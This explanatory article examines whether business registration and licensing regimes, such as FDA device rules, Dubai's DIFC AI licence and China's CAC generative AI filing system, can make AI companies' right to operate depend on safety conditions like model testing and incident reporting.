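# Whether business registration and licensing of AI companies can carry safety conditions

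## Registration, licences and conditions: what the words mean

Registering businesses means keeping a list of them, while licensing an activity means forbidding it to anyone without permission. States have long used both on trades from taxi driving to medicine, and in recent years they have begun to use them on companies that develop or sell artificial intelligence (AI). The main regimes are in Dubai, China and New York, with New York's starting in January 2027. Some lawmakers and researchers want such rules to make a company's right to do business depend on how safely it builds and releases its AI systems. Whether that can work depends partly on legal details that are easy to miss, because people use "registered" and "licensed" almost interchangeably.

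### Lists, filings and permissions

The economist Milton Friedman (1962) distinguished three levels of control over occupations in *Capitalism and Freedom*, where he argued against most licensing. Under registration, people who do a certain kind of work put their names on an official list, perhaps for a fee, and the authority cannot turn away anyone who is willing to sign up. He gave the example of taxi drivers, who each have a number in the cab so that a passenger robbed by a driver can identify him. Under certification, an authority vouches for a person's skill but leaves everyone else free to practise. In most American states of his day, anybody could work as an accountant, but only people who had passed an examination could use the title "certified public accountant". Under licensing, a person needs permission to work at all and risks a fine or jail without it.

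Registering an AI company or product means entering it on an official list, normally without judging whether it is safe. A licence is a permission that an authority can refuse or withdraw, and a licence condition is a duty that the holder must meet to obtain or keep the licence.

Friedman thought certification could do nearly everything people wanted from licensing, because informed buyers can choose for themselves. He also expected established practitioners to capture any licensing scheme and use it to keep newcomers out. But he acknowledged one serious argument for licensing, which was harm to third parties, such as an epidemic started by an incompetent physician. Most of the safety conditions proposed for AI concern this kind of harm, and a certificate does little to protect people who never bought the product.

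The name of a scheme is a poor guide to what it does. The US Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how federal agencies act, defines "license" to include registrations, certificates, charters and approvals. *The Permit Power Revisited* (Biber and Ruhl, 2016) therefore defines a permit by its features. An agency acting under a statute, with discretion that courts can review, grants permission for something the law would otherwise prohibit. A scheme in which the agency must accept everyone who fills in the form is not a permit under this definition, whatever it is called.

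Biber and Ruhl arrange the wide range of schemes between the bare list and the full licence by their default rule, from activity that is lawful until the agency withdraws approval to activity that is unlawful until the agency grants it. They place the notice-of-intent system, in which a company tells the agency what it plans and goes ahead unless the agency moves to stop it, close to the permissive end. The Chinese filing procedure (*beian*) belongs somewhere on this scale. A company submits a service's details to the authorities, who then issue a filing number. The filing amounts to registration if the company may operate while it waits and the authorities always issue the number. It amounts to a licence if the company must wait and the authorities can withhold the number.

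### Rules on a company and rules on a product

Any of these instruments can apply to a company or to something it makes. An entity-level rule applies to a company because of what it is or does as a whole. A model-level rule applies to a single AI model (the trained program at the core of an AI product) or system, and the company must meet it again for each new one. The American medical device industry has had both kinds of rule for decades, with the second kind applying to devices instead of models.

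The company layer starts with registration. Under the U.S. Code's *Registration of producers of drugs or devices*, anyone who owns or runs a plant that makes devices must give the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) their name and places of business every year between October 1 and December 31, along with a list of the devices made there. The FDA is the federal agency that regulates medicines and medical devices. The fee is $13,785 for the year starting October 2026, according to the FDA's *Medical Device User Fee Amendments (MDUFA)*. The FDA does not judge whether the plant is well run or the devices are safe as part of registration.

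An FDA rule bars companies from presenting registration as approval. Section 807.39 of title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations, *Misbranding by reference to establishment registration or to registration number*, states that registration "does not in any way denote approval of the establishment or its products". It treats any claim that uses a registration number to give an impression of official approval as misbranding, the offence of selling a product under false or misleading labelling. Companies and their agents have still tried to imply approval. The law firm Goodwin's *Avoiding Misbranding* (2022) describes FDA warning letters about registration certificates that looked like government documents. Some carried disclaimers denying any FDA endorsement, but the FDA still found them misleading because readers could easily overlook the small print.

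Registration is still useful, mostly because inspectors can use the register to find out where to go. Congress paired registration with inspection from the start because it found that effective regulation of the drug trade needed both, as the FDA's *CPG Sec. 400.100 Drugs, Human* recounts. Every registered plant is open to inspectors, and the FDA chooses which device plants to visit by risk, based on factors such as past recalls and earlier violations. Manufacturers must also follow entity-level safety rules. They must run a quality management system covering design, production and storage, and must report incidents in which a device may have contributed to a death or serious injury, as the FDA's *Overview of Device Regulation* explains.

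At the product layer, the requirements depend on risk. The FDA sorts devices into three classes. Most devices in Class I, the lowest-risk class, need no review before sale. For most Class II devices, the maker must submit a premarket notification, called a 510(k) after the section of the act that created it, and wait for a letter from the FDA before selling. Class III devices, which pose the greatest risk, mostly need premarket approval, for which the maker must supply clinical data. The fees give an idea of the difference in scrutiny. A 510(k) costs $28,653, while a premarket approval costs $636,732, about 46 times the cost of registering a plant.

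FDA clearance for one device does not give its maker a general right to sell others. Even a significant change to the same device requires a new 510(k), because there is no procedure for amending an old one. The FDA's *Is a new 510(k) required for a modification to the device?* gives examples such as moving a device from hospital use to home use and changing its software in a way that introduces a new risk of significant harm. For smaller changes, the FDA requires no new submission and relies on the company-wide rules for quality systems.

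Congress has also deliberately kept the layers separate. Since 1997 the FDA has generally been unable to refuse a 510(k) because the maker breaks the rules on good manufacturing practice, unless the breach is likely to present a serious risk to health. A company can therefore get a product cleared despite breaking those rules, and following them does not remove the need for clearance.

At the product layer, premarket approval examines a device's safety, but the 510(k) mostly does not, because the FDA asks only whether the new device is "substantially equivalent" to one already lawfully on sale. *Medical Devices and the Public's Health* (2011), the Institute of Medicine's review of the system's first 35 years, concluded that, with limited exceptions, a finding of equivalence reflects no evaluation of the safety or effectiveness of either device. The FDA turned down only 1 to 4 percent of submissions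 a year between 1976 and 2009. A rule can therefore require permission to sell a product without anyone ever judging whether it is safe.

### What a condition needs in order to bind

A safety condition is easy to write into a law or a licence, but it changes what companies do only if five things are in place. The device industry has an example of each, and several of those examples are failures.

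The authority has to be able to refuse permission or take it away. Under the 1976 law, a maker gave 90 days' notice of a new device and could then start selling it unless the FDA had objected. The trade reporter Dickinson (1996) describes a device that went on sale on day 91, five days before the FDA sent its objection. In 1990 Congress gave the agency power to issue an order permitting sale, so makers could no longer start selling just because the FDA had not objected.

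An authority needs a written standard to hold a company to. The 1976 law provided for performance standards for Class II devices, but the FDA, short of money and staff, largely failed to write them. As a result, according to the Institute of Medicine, devices that Congress had singled out as needing more control came to market by passing the same test as the simplest ones.

Somebody has to be able to check whether companies comply. By Dickinson's account, when the FDA inspected device companies in the years before 1996, it found faults in the complaint files and incident reporting of about 80 percent of them. All of those companies already had a legal duty to report, but it took inspections to find out how few were doing it properly.

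A penalty deters a breach only when the penalty, multiplied by the probability that an authority catches the company and imposes it, exceeds what the company gains. If skipping a test earns a company an extra $100 million by getting its product to market early, and the chance of discovery is one in ten, the penalty would have to exceed $1 billion. Dickinson explains poor reporting by device makers in much the same way, saying that companies hesitate to report complaints promptly because doing so may invite a lawsuit. Withdrawing a licence is a strong sanction partly because the more business a company stands to lose, the larger the penalty.

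Finally, the rule has to reach the companies that matter. In the first five years of the device law, many firms refused to register or said they had not known they had to. Foreign firms are harder to reach, and there are many of them. In the 2025 fiscal year, 54 percent of the roughly 30,000 registered device plants were abroad, according to the FDA's *Medical Device User Fee Amendments FY2028-2032 (MDUFA VI)*. A foreign plant that ships to the United States must register and name an American agent, and the government can refuse its goods at the border, but a product delivered over the internet does not pass through a border check.

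The power to refuse is the only item on this list that a safety rule can sometimes do without. A duty backed by heavy fines can bind a company that doesn't need permission, as with the duty of device makers to report incidents. But a regulator with the power to refuse can stop a product before it hurts anyone. How much that matters depends on whether later fines and recalls can repair the damage.

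### What "safety conditions" could mean for an AI company

Five possible safety conditions come up most often. The first is testing, before release, whether a model has dangerous abilities, such as helping somebody make a biological weapon or break into computer systems. The second is security for model weights, the numbers that a model acquires in training, because anyone who copies them can run the model without the developer's safeguards. The third is incident reporting, which means telling an authority about serious harm or a near miss within a set time. The fourth is keeping and following a safety framework, a written policy on how the company tests for severe risks and what it does when it finds them. An official can quickly check that this document exists, but checking that staff follow it takes something closer to a factory inspection. The fifth is the ability to halt a release, either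 inside the company or by order of an authority. This matters most for models whose weights a developer publishes for download, because nobody can recall the copies.

Some of these conditions apply to the company and others to its products. Weight security and incident reporting resemble the device industry's quality and reporting rules, which apply to a maker's whole range. Testing and halting a release concern one model at a time, as premarket review concerns one device. A safety framework belongs to both groups, because a company writes a single policy and then has to apply it afresh to every new model.

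A rule of either kind must also define whom it covers. The FDA sorts devices by type and intended use, but a general-purpose AI model has no single intended use. Regulators worry most about frontier models, the most capable general-purpose ones, and lawmakers usually identify them by training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used in training. A common figure for the largest models is 10^26 FLOP. Ten thousand chips, each performing a thousand trillion operations a second, would need about 116 days to do that many.

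A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a rule applies. A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability shown by testing. A compute threshold is easier to apply in advance, because a developer can estimate compute before training starts but can't test a model until it exists. However, compute is only a rough guide to ability. Developers keep finding ways to get more ability from the same amount of compute, so a model below the threshold this year may do what only a model above it could do last year.

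## The Dubai AI licence

A company that wants to build or sell AI products from the Dubai International Financial Centre (DIFC) can take out a Dubai AI licence. The DIFC is a free zone, a district of the city with its own commercial law, courts and registrar of companies. The licence costs $1,500 a year after a 90 percent subsidy. The law behind it gives the registrar fairly strong powers over companies on its register. Very few of these powers have anything to do with AI, although the licence's name suggests that Dubai already makes AI companies ask permission, as many campaigners want other governments to do.

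### What a company gets

The current licence is the third version. In 2022 the DIFC and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) federal government's AI office launched an AI and coding licence. It was meant to encourage investment in AI and attract companies and coders to the country, according to the UAE Government's page *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and coding licence*. Holders could work at the DIFC Innovation Hub, which then hosted more than 500 firms, according to Dubai Media Office's *DIFC Launches Ground Breaking Artificial Intelligence*. Their employees could apply for Golden Visas, the country's long-term residence permits.

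In 2023 a new campus for AI and Web3 companies began offering its own licences, which the DIFC issued. Web3 is a loose name for software built on blockchains. Dubai Media Office's *Dubai AI and Web 3.0 Campus introduces specialised licensing solutions* lists the activities the licences covered, including AI research and consultancy, IT infrastructure, and technology research and development.

The Dubai AI licence followed in 2024, along with the Dubai AI Campus. BSA Law's *DIFC AI and Innovation Licences*, a guide for founders, compares it with the DIFC's general licence for start-ups. Both have the same subsidised fee, but the AI licence adds a place on the campus, where companies get cloud credits, preferential prices from cloud providers, AI hardware and accelerator programmes. Neither licence allows a company to provide financial services or trade in physical goods, because both cover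 only "unregulated activities".

In the Dubai International Financial Centre (DIFC), a company that wants to manage a small investment fund needs authorisation from a separate regulator, the Dubai Financial Services Authority (DFSA), but a company that wants to train a large AI model does not. The licensed activities are also broad. BSA's examples for the start-up licence include "Software House" and "Technology Research & Development", and a founder can pick several at no extra cost. Categories like these don't distinguish a company that trains its own models from one that adds a chat interface to somebody else's.

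The licence has done well at attracting companies, as its designers wanted. In July 2026 the DIFC counted 1,933 AI, fintech and innovation companies, 39 percent more than a year before, according to Dubai Media Office's *DIFC records industry-leading achievements in H1 2026* (2026). It had 10,018 active companies of all kinds. In October the AI campus alone had more than 500 AI companies, and the Crown Prince of Dubai approved a target of more than 1,000 companies and 5,000 skilled jobs by 2030, as TAG 91.1's *H.H. Sheikh Hamdan* reported.

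Semafor's *Dubai business hub tops 10,000 companies* (2026) points out that those totals don't show the scale of the companies' operations. The 2030 target works out at about five jobs per company, which suggests that most are small. Hardly any company of that size will train a frontier model, so the licence mostly covers firms that regulators of catastrophic risk would worry about least.

### Incorporation and licence in one step

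Under DIFC's *Operating Regulations* (2023), the registrar "shall issue" a company's commercial licence at the same time as its certificate of incorporation. The application to incorporate also counts as the application for the licence, so there is no separate stage at which an official considers whether the company should be allowed to do this kind of work.

The regulations state that a licence's purpose is "to expedite contracting for municipal and commercial services" that the company needs to set up and run its premises. A company shows the licence when it wants an electricity supply or an office lease.

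A licence records ten things, including the holder's name, legal structure and address, its permitted activities, the people who can sign for it, the dates of issue and expiry, and the terms of any condition. The registrar also collects information on who ultimately owns the company. Applicants supply the same information however dangerous their models are, and none of it concerns what the models can do, how the company has tested them or who could steal them.

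Despite its name, then, the licence is closer to registration, except that the registrar can also take it away.

### What the registrar can do to a licence holder

DIFC's *Operating Law* (2018) sets out the registrar's powers. Nobody may do business "in or from the DIFC" without being incorporated or registered there (Article 8(1)), and a licence holder may carry on only the activities on its licence (Article 9(5)). A licence lasts twelve months (Article 9(9)), and the company files a statement confirming its details with each renewal. Between renewals it must report changes within 30 days and keep a registered office in the zone. It must also tell the registrar about its own likely breaches of the laws the registrar administers.

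The registrar has wide power to revoke or suspend a licence or vary its terms (Article 9(6)). Under Article 9(8), the registrar can do this without a request from the holder if the company or its staff have broken, are breaking or are likely to break "any DIFC laws, rules or regulations", or if revocation is "necessary or desirable in the interests of the DIFC". The registrar has to follow set procedures and give written notice, but the decision can take effect on the date of the notice.

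Under Articles 23 and 24, the registrar can appoint inspectors, who can enter business premises in working hours, copy information "stored in any form", interview people under oath and require help from anyone who may know something relevant. If the evidence is abroad, inspectors can ask a foreign authority for help or apply to the DIFC Court for an order. These powers would let an inspector read a company's test results. However, the registrar can appoint inspectors only to serve its objectives or to investigate a suspected breach of the laws it administers, and none of those laws requires an AI company to have test results.

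The most severe sanction, under Article 32, is striking a company off the register, which dissolves it. The company's property then passes to the DIFC Authority, which runs the zone, although a court can later restore the company.

The fines are small by comparison. The March 2022 text of the law sets a general fine of up to $15,000 for breaches of the law or its regulations. An amendment law from DIFC (2024) raised that to $100,000, with effect from 8 March 2024 according to Finance Middle East's *Dubai's DIFC enacts comprehensive legal revisions to enhance regulatory framework* (2024). It did not change the fines for specific breaches, so the general maximum is now, oddly, twice the maximum for doing business without permission.

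| Breach | Article | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|
| General fine for breaking the law or its regulations | 34(1) | $100,000 |
| Doing business in the DIFC without permission | 8(1) | $50,000 |
| Carrying on activities outside the licence | 9(5) | $25,000 |
| Failing to renew the licence | 9(11) | $25,000 |
| Disobeying, misleading or obstructing an inspector | 24, 26 | $25,000 |
| Disobeying a direction from the registrar | 31(2) | $25,000 |
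| Withholding information from the registrar | 30(1) | $15,000 |
| Carrying on the main business outside the DIFC | 13(3) | $15,000 |

The largest fine, $100,000, would be significant for a start-up that pays $1,500 for its licence but negligible for a company that spends tens of millions of dollars on training a model. If the larger company had a one-in-ten chance of being caught, its expected fine would be at most $10,000.

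The DIFC has since changed the rules in other ways, but none of the changes concern AI safety. In October 2025 it amended the Operating Regulations to let it collect a 7 percent sales fee from hotels and places that serve alcohol, according to Mondo Visione's *DIFC announces consultation of amendments to the DIFC Real Property Law* (2025). In 2026 it consulted on clarifying the registrar's power to demand information, including financial information, and on sharing some of it for statistical purposes, according to Zawya's *DIFC announces consultation of amended Prescribed Company Regulations* (2026).

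### Could the registrar add a safety condition?

If the registrar required every AI licence holder to test new models for dangerous abilities before release, the lawfulness of that condition would depend on two provisions of the same article, which support different answers.

Article 7(3)(e) favours the registrar because it broadly allows the issue of a licence "subject to any conditions or restrictions" where the registrar considers it appropriate. Article 9(6) also lets the registrar vary the terms of licences already in force. The phrase "interests of the DIFC" is broad enough to include safety, because a disaster caused by a company with a DIFC licence would hurt a financial centre that depends on its reputation. The first of the registrar's statutory objectives begins with the words "to promote good practices", and a lawyer for the registrar could argue that testing a powerful model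 before releasing it is good practice.

The difficulty is Article 7(2), under which the registrar must use these powers "only in pursuit of the Registrar's objectives". Article 7(1) lists five:

- promoting good practices and observance of the laws that the registrar administers
- administering those laws effectively and transparently
- preventing and detecting breaches of them
- keeping reliable public registers
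- promoting compliance with rules on information exchange, money laundering, terrorist financing, unlawful organisations and sanctions.

These laws mostly govern companies, partnerships, non-profits and foundations, so "good practices" most naturally means good practice in running a company, such as keeping proper accounts. A regulator of company records could hardly claim to be pursuing these objectives by ordering a test for bioweapons knowledge.

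English case law would probably help a company that challenged such a condition in the DIFC Court. International common law supplements DIFC statutes, as amendments made in November 2024 confirmed. *Common Law Meets Common Sense* (2026), by Akin, the law firm whose lawyers drafted the amendments, explains the change. In *Padfield v Minister of Agriculture* (1968), the House of Lords held that a minister must use a discretion to promote the purposes of the statute that grants it, however broadly the statute seems to be worded. In *Newbury District Council v Secretary of State for the Environment* (1981), a council had allowed a company to use old aircraft hangars as warehouses on condition that it later demolished them. The Lords held the condition invalid because it did not fairly relate to the change of use the council was permitting. A DIFC judge who followed these cases would find that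 model testing has little to do with the registrar's job.

The Operating Regulations also treat conditions narrowly. A company applies for a "restricted licence" when its activity is "of a limited, restricted or investigative nature". The examples of restrictions cover what the company may do and where in the zone it may do it, but not how carefully it must do it. But a holder that breaches a condition loses the licence as if the registrar had never granted it, and also faces the general fine of up to $100,000.

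The narrower reading seems better, so the registrar probably can't require safety testing under the present law. The law would more likely allow conditions closer to the registrar's ordinary work. For instance, an AI company could have to declare each year whether it trains its own models and how much computing power it used. That would serve the objective of keeping a reliable register, and the registrar already has powers to check the answers.

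The legal obstacle is also easy to remove. Article 7(2) lets the Ruler of Dubai give the registrar powers and objectives through any other law, decree or direction. A short direction on AI would therefore be enough to allow safety conditions, without a parliamentary debate.

The DIFC's Operating Regulations already make set trading hours a licence condition for certain retailers, along with any other restrictions that the registrar imposes. A shop that opens at the wrong time can lose its licence. AI companies currently have no comparable duty concerning their models. The DIFC Authority's board wrote the retail rule, and it could write one for AI companies if it stayed within its powers under the Operating Law.

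Under Article 36, the registrar can accept a written undertaking from a company and go to court if the company breaks it. The court can then order the company to hand over any profit it made from the breach, so the penalty would rise with the profit, unlike the fixed fines. But an undertaking must also serve the registrar's objectives, and a company must be willing to offer one.

### Two regulators that do attach conditions

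Other authorities in the UAE routinely attach conditions to business licences. Abu Dhabi Global Market (ADGM), a financial free zone in the neighbouring emirate, requires a licence for any "controlled activity" listed under its Commercial Licensing Regulations 2015, and separate rules set the licence conditions. Some conditions apply only to particular trades, such as setting up and administering companies for other people.

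The conditions mostly concern business conduct, so ADGM does not regulate AI safety any more than the DIFC does. But its method is better suited to setting safety conditions. The rule-makers name an activity, then publish the conditions for everyone who does it. A company can read them before it applies, and it would struggle to argue that an official had invented a condition for an ulterior purpose. Abu Dhabi could license the training of large models by adding that activity to the list and writing conditions for it.

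Dubai's Virtual Assets Regulatory Authority (VARA) goes much further. The emirate set it up in 2022 to license cryptocurrency businesses everywhere in Dubai except the DIFC. A company needs permission for each kind of activity, such as running an exchange or holding customers' coins. Every licence holder must follow VARA's rulebooks, one of which covers technology.

The Technology and Information Rulebook requires licence holders to have independent auditors carry out penetration tests, in which hired experts try to break into a company's systems. The tests must happen at least once a year and before the company introduces any new system, application or product. Because the licence covers the company and the testing duty applies to each new product, VARA doesn't need to issue a fresh licence for every piece of software. An AI licence could have a similar clause that applies to each new model.

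The comparison has limits. Penetration testing is an established trade, and a break-in at an exchange costs the company and its customers money, so the company has its own reasons to want a good test. Tests for whether an AI model would help somebody build a weapon are newer, and most of the people harmed would not be customers. A clause that only required "testing" would let the company decide what counted as a pass. VARA's conditions also depend on a specialised regulator that supervises licensed companies and acts against unlicensed ones. Waystone's *WCS ME Regulatory Update July 2026* (2026) reports enforcement action over unlicensed virtual asset activities. The DIFC registrar, by contrast, is responsible for more than 10,000 companies of every sort.

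### Regulation 10: a rule for AI systems

The DIFC has one rule about how AI systems behave, but it is part of data protection law and is separate from the AI licence. Regulation 10 of the Data Protection Regulations, which took effect in September 2023, covers systems that operate with some autonomy, process personal data and generate output from it. The main duties fall on the deployer, the company for whose benefit the system runs, and the operator, a company that runs it on the deployer's behalf.

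When people first use such a system, they must receive a notice that explains what the processing is for and that the system processes data without a human directing each step. The company must keep a register of how the system uses personal data. The system's design must also follow general principles such as fairness, transparency and security.

The strictest duties concern high-risk processing, such as large-scale use of health data or automated decisions with legal effects on people. A company may use an AI system for such processing only if the system meets audit and certification requirements set by the Commissioner of Data Protection. The system may process data only for purposes that a human has defined or approved. The company must also appoint an Autonomous Systems Officer (ASO), a post modelled on the data protection officer.

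In the summer of 2026 the DIFC consulted on amendments to clarify the certification requirements and the ASO's role. Comments closed on 18 July, according to Mid-East.info's *DIFC announces consultation of amended DIFC Data Protection Regulations* (2026). The regulation was almost three years old by then, and the need to clarify its two most demanding requirements suggests that companies had found them hard to apply.

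Regulation 10 is much closer to a model-level rule than anything in the Operating Law. Its certificate covers a specific system, so a company can't certify one system and then use another for high-risk work. The certificate is also required before use, and somebody has to examine the system to grant it.

The weak point of Regulation 10 is that it applies only to systems that handle personal data. It covers a chatbot that answers staff questions about their pay, but not a model trained only on protein sequences, which could help somebody design a more dangerous virus. Large language models usually do contain personal data, since developers train them on text from the web, but an auditor applying the rule would ask about privacy and fairness, not whether the model could write a cyberattack.

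Enforcement is fairly modest. Bird & Bird's *DIFC enacts amendments to Data Protection Law* reports that, under recent changes, fines range from $25,000 to $50,000 for failures such as not notifying the commissioner of data processing or skipping a mandatory impact assessment. Amendments in force since 15 July 2025 gave individuals a right to sue and revised the provisions on the law's reach outside the zone. Dubai Media Office's *DIFC announces enactment of amendments to select DIFC legislation* (2025) describes those revisions as clarifications.

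The one link between these rules and the AI licence is that the registrar may revoke a licence for a breach of any DIFC law, not only the laws that the registrar administers. A company that used an uncertified AI system for high-risk processing would breach the Data Protection Regulations, which would give the registrar a ground for revocation. The company would then lose its right to do business in the zone, which could cost it far more than $50,000. This is the only place in the existing rules where an AI company's licence depends, even indirectly, on a check of its AI system. It needs no new licence condition, because Article 9(8) already connects every DIFC rule to the licence. If the DIFC wrote a safety rule for AI models, the registrar could also revoke a company's licence for breaching that rule.

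### How far the licence reaches

All of this applies to companies that do business in or from the DIFC, and a company can easily operate elsewhere. It can incorporate on the Dubai mainland, in another free zone or in Abu Dhabi. It can also stay in California and sell access to customers in Dubai over the internet, without an office there. The Operating Law requires a licence holder to carry on its principal business in the DIFC, but the registrar can waive this requirement, and the maximum fine for breaching it is $15,000.

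The DIFC faces strong competition for these companies from Abu Dhabi and Riyadh, according to Semafor, and a company that disliked a new safety condition could move to either. The DIFC Authority's board also appoints the registrar and can dismiss them, after consulting the zone's president. The registrar has a legal duty to act independently, but the Authority has just taken on a target of doubling the number of AI companies by 2030, and revoking AI licences would make that target harder to reach. The "interests of the DIFC" can justify either including a safety condition or leaving one out.

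The DIFC could offer visas, cloud credits and a place on the campus only to companies that follow a safety standard, since it chooses whether to give these benefits. This might influence small companies, which need the help, but it would have little effect on a large developer. If $1,500 is a tenth of the full price, the subsidy is worth about $13,500 a year, which is negligible for a company that trains frontier models.

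Access to customers matters more. A federal decree-law of November 2026 deals with serving customers on the mainland, the part of the UAE outside the free zones. The more mainland customers a DIFC licence lets its holder serve, the more the holder would lose if the registrar revoked it. Revocation cannot affect a foreign developer that never took out a licence.

A regulator can partly avoid this problem by basing its rules on where the customers are. VARA applies its marketing rules to companies that promote crypto products to people in the UAE, whether or not they hold a licence. In 2023 it fined the exchange OPNX 10 million dirhams, about $2.7 million, for breaking them. That is 27 times the largest fine in the DIFC's Operating Law. OPNX had not paid by August of that year.

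## China's filing system: how a notice became prior approval

China's rules for generative AI cover any company that offers a service to the public in mainland China, even if it has no office there. The main requirement is a filing number from the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC, 国家网信办). On paper, a company can launch its service and submit the forms within ten working days, but in practice the maker of a public chatbot has to let officials test it and wait for them to accept it before launch.

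### The rules as written

The CAC and three other agencies created the algorithm filing procedure in rules that took effect in March 2022. The rules deal mainly with recommendation algorithms, which decide what people see in news feeds, search results and shopping apps. Toner, Creemers and Webster (2022) translated them as *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions*.

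Article 24 applies to services with "public opinion properties" or "social mobilization capabilities". Within ten working days of starting such a service, a provider must submit its name, the type of algorithm, a self-assessment report and the text it proposes to publish. Under Article 25, the authorities have 30 working days to grant the filing and issue a number if the materials are complete. Missing materials are the only ground for refusal in the article.

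If the company and the office both took all the time they were allowed, the service would run lawfully for eight weeks before it had a number, so the filing is a notice after the event. The same rules use a different word, permit (*xuke*), where the state wants to decide beforehand. Under Article 13, anyone who provides online news needs a permit.

The phrase about public opinion is broader than it sounds. 解 and 赵 (2023), in *生成式人工智能服务算法备案和安全评估要求初步分析*, a guide from the law firm Han Kun, advised clients to read it broadly. An older rule gives forums, chat rooms, short videos and livestreams as examples, and the lawyers thought almost any service open to the general public might qualify. A test version with enough users could also qualify.

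In January 2023 a second set of rules extended the duty to "deep synthesis", the Chinese legal term for AI-made text, voices, images and video. AGORA's *Provisions on the Administration of Deep Synthesis Internet Information Services* (2022) gives the text in English. Both the companies that supply the underlying technology and those that run the service must file. Article 13 also requires app stores to check whether a service has completed its filing and security assessment, and to keep out or remove any that break the rules. A company can hardly use the ten-day grace period to launch first and file later if the store checks for the filing before listing the app. Regulators still accepted late filers. After the CAC published its first list of deep-synthesis filings in June 2023, Global Times reported that the regulator had asked providers who had not yet filed to do so as soon as possible.

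The rules for chatbots came in August 2023 (translated in AGORA's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, 2023). Article 17 requires services that can influence public opinion to carry out security assessments "in accordance with relevant state provisions" and to file under the 2022 rules, so the ten-day notice carries over unchanged. Article 23 adds that companies must obtain a permit where another law requires one, so the drafters evidently didn't regard the filing as a permit.

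They also had a legal reason to avoid the word. China's Administrative Licensing Law of 2003 does not allow ministries to create new licences through their own rules. The CAC and six other bodies issued the 2023 measures as ministry rules, so a licence for chatbots would have needed a law or a State Council regulation to authorise it.

The security assessment requirement left room for prior approval because the measures don't specify which "state provisions" govern it. 解 and 赵 found several candidates. Under 2018 rules, companies assess themselves and report to the police. The telecoms ministry has its own assessment standards. Under 2017 rules for online news, a company that has assessed itself must then ask the CAC to organise an assessment. The April 2023 draft of the measures pointed to a government assessment of new technologies, but the final text refers only to "state provisions".

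### What a company has to do

Two procedures now run side by side in what lawyers call the "dual filing" system. The best account of it in English is *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, by Bit Wise, a pseudonymous contributor to the newsletter ChinaTalk. Between April and June 2024, Bit Wise interviewed several Chinese lawyers who had guided AI companies through the process. The lawyers sometimes contradicted each other, and the procedure was changing during the interviews.

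The first procedure is the ordinary algorithm filing, which is mostly paperwork. A company registers on the CAC's filing website and enters its own details, which officials must approve before it can add details of the algorithm and the product. It also uploads a document on how it organises responsibility for algorithm security and a report assessing its own algorithm.

Sheehan and Du (2022), in *What China's Algorithm Registry Reveals about AI Governance*, used the website's user manual to work out what else the CAC asks for. Companies have to name each data set used to train the algorithm and its source, but they apparently don't have to hand over code. Very little of this becomes public. According to the entry for the "hot search" list on Weibo, a social network, the algorithm adds up search, discussion and sharing figures and multiplies the total by an interaction rate, which an outsider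 could have guessed. By August 2023 the process usually took two or three months instead of 30 working days, because officials often asked for more material. Even so, Bit Wise's sources regarded it as largely a formality.

The second procedure is much harder and applies to generative AI offered to the public. The company submits a security self-assessment, its user agreement, its rules for the people who label training data, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions to the CAC's provincial office. It also creates test accounts so that officials can use the model before launch. If officials object to the answers, mostly because they contain content the state prohibits, the company adjusts the model and officials test it again. This can take several rounds.

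The provincial office then passes the file up to the national CAC, according to *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, a guide from Guangzhou's industry bureau. When the CAC accepts the filing, it publishes the service's name and number in a list separate from the ordinary algorithm registry. The company has to display the number in its product.

Nobody outside the system knows exactly who does the testing. Some of the lawyers said that provincial offices test the models themselves, and others that they only forward documents. Some had heard that the CAC uses outside agencies, and a tender from the Shanghai office (上海网信办) makes this plausible. In the tender, *互联网新技术新应用安全评估专项*, the office asks a contractor for at least 28 security assessments of online services, including generative AI, and for at least twelve person-months of on-site staff to answer companies' questions and help them fill in the filing forms.

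Shanghai's public notice on the procedure, issued by the city's office in April 2024, shows how far practice had moved from the ten-day rule. According to Mok's (2024) summary in *Announcement on Accepting the Record Filing of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, the filing applies where a service "is to be offered" to the public. The 2022 rules count the days from launch, but this wording implies that the launch hasn't happened yet. One of Bit Wise's lawyers said, "Practice started first, and then formal law-making may follow later."

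### A shorter route for borrowed models

Many AI products run on somebody else's model instead of their own, using an application programming interface (API), a connection that lets one program use another. If that model already has a filing number, the product needs only registration (*dengji*) with the CAC's local office, not the full filing. The product must then show which filed model it uses and give the model's filing number or its own registration number.

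There was little sign of this route when Bit Wise did the interviews. One lawyer said then that the CAC was struggling with the volume of filings and was thinking of reserving the thorough procedure for high-risk models. In August 2024 the head of the CAC promised to streamline the process and cut companies' costs. The shorter route reduces the CAC's workload, but eligibility depends on whether a product uses a filed model, not on how risky it is. A tutoring app and a medical chatbot can both use it if they call the same model.

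The arrangement makes each full filing more important, because one round of testing covers every product that relies on the model. It also probably means much less scrutiny of what each product adds, such as its instructions to the model or the documents it draws on.

### Registration or licence?

Angela Huyue Zhang, a legal scholar, wrote that many AI firms only have to register their security assessments with local CAC offices and don't need a licence before launch. But Matt Sheehan, of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, wrote that regulators had come to treat registration more like licensing.

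Zhang relies on lawyers' observations about companies' formal duties, and the legal texts support her. Sheehan, who looks at how officials behave, says they withheld their acceptance until they were satisfied that a model was safe and secure.

Sheehan's description is more accurate for public chatbots. Bit Wise's interviews indicate that the maker of a public chatbot has to wait, and that officials can keep it offline by asking for another round of changes. The filing therefore amounts to a licence on Biber and Ruhl's scale. Zhang's description fits the ordinary algorithm filing, which companies can expect to complete if their paperwork is in order. API-based products are harder to classify. The Chinese term for their registration number literally means "going-online number", which suggests local offices expect to issue it before launch, but their checks seem to be light.

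The interviews are more than two years old, and the CAC has changed a good deal since. In February 2026 Beijing officials said that one-to-one guidance for companies had cut the city's average filing time to two months, according to GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026). The CAC has also begun to count some kinds of service separately, such as AI that runs on phones and chatbots that imitate human companions. Companion services now need a CAC security assessment when they reach certain thresholds, such as a million registered users.

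None of this has turned the procedure back into a notice. *Cybersecurity 2026*, by Yin, Deng and colleagues at the law firm Fangda (2026), treats the dual filing as a settled requirement. In its example, a product that combines generative AI with a search algorithm and a ranking algorithm needs the generative AI filing for the first part and the ordinary filing for the other two. It also says the CAC is more cautious about products that depend on foreign software or servers. That caution would make little sense if officials only checked that the forms were complete.

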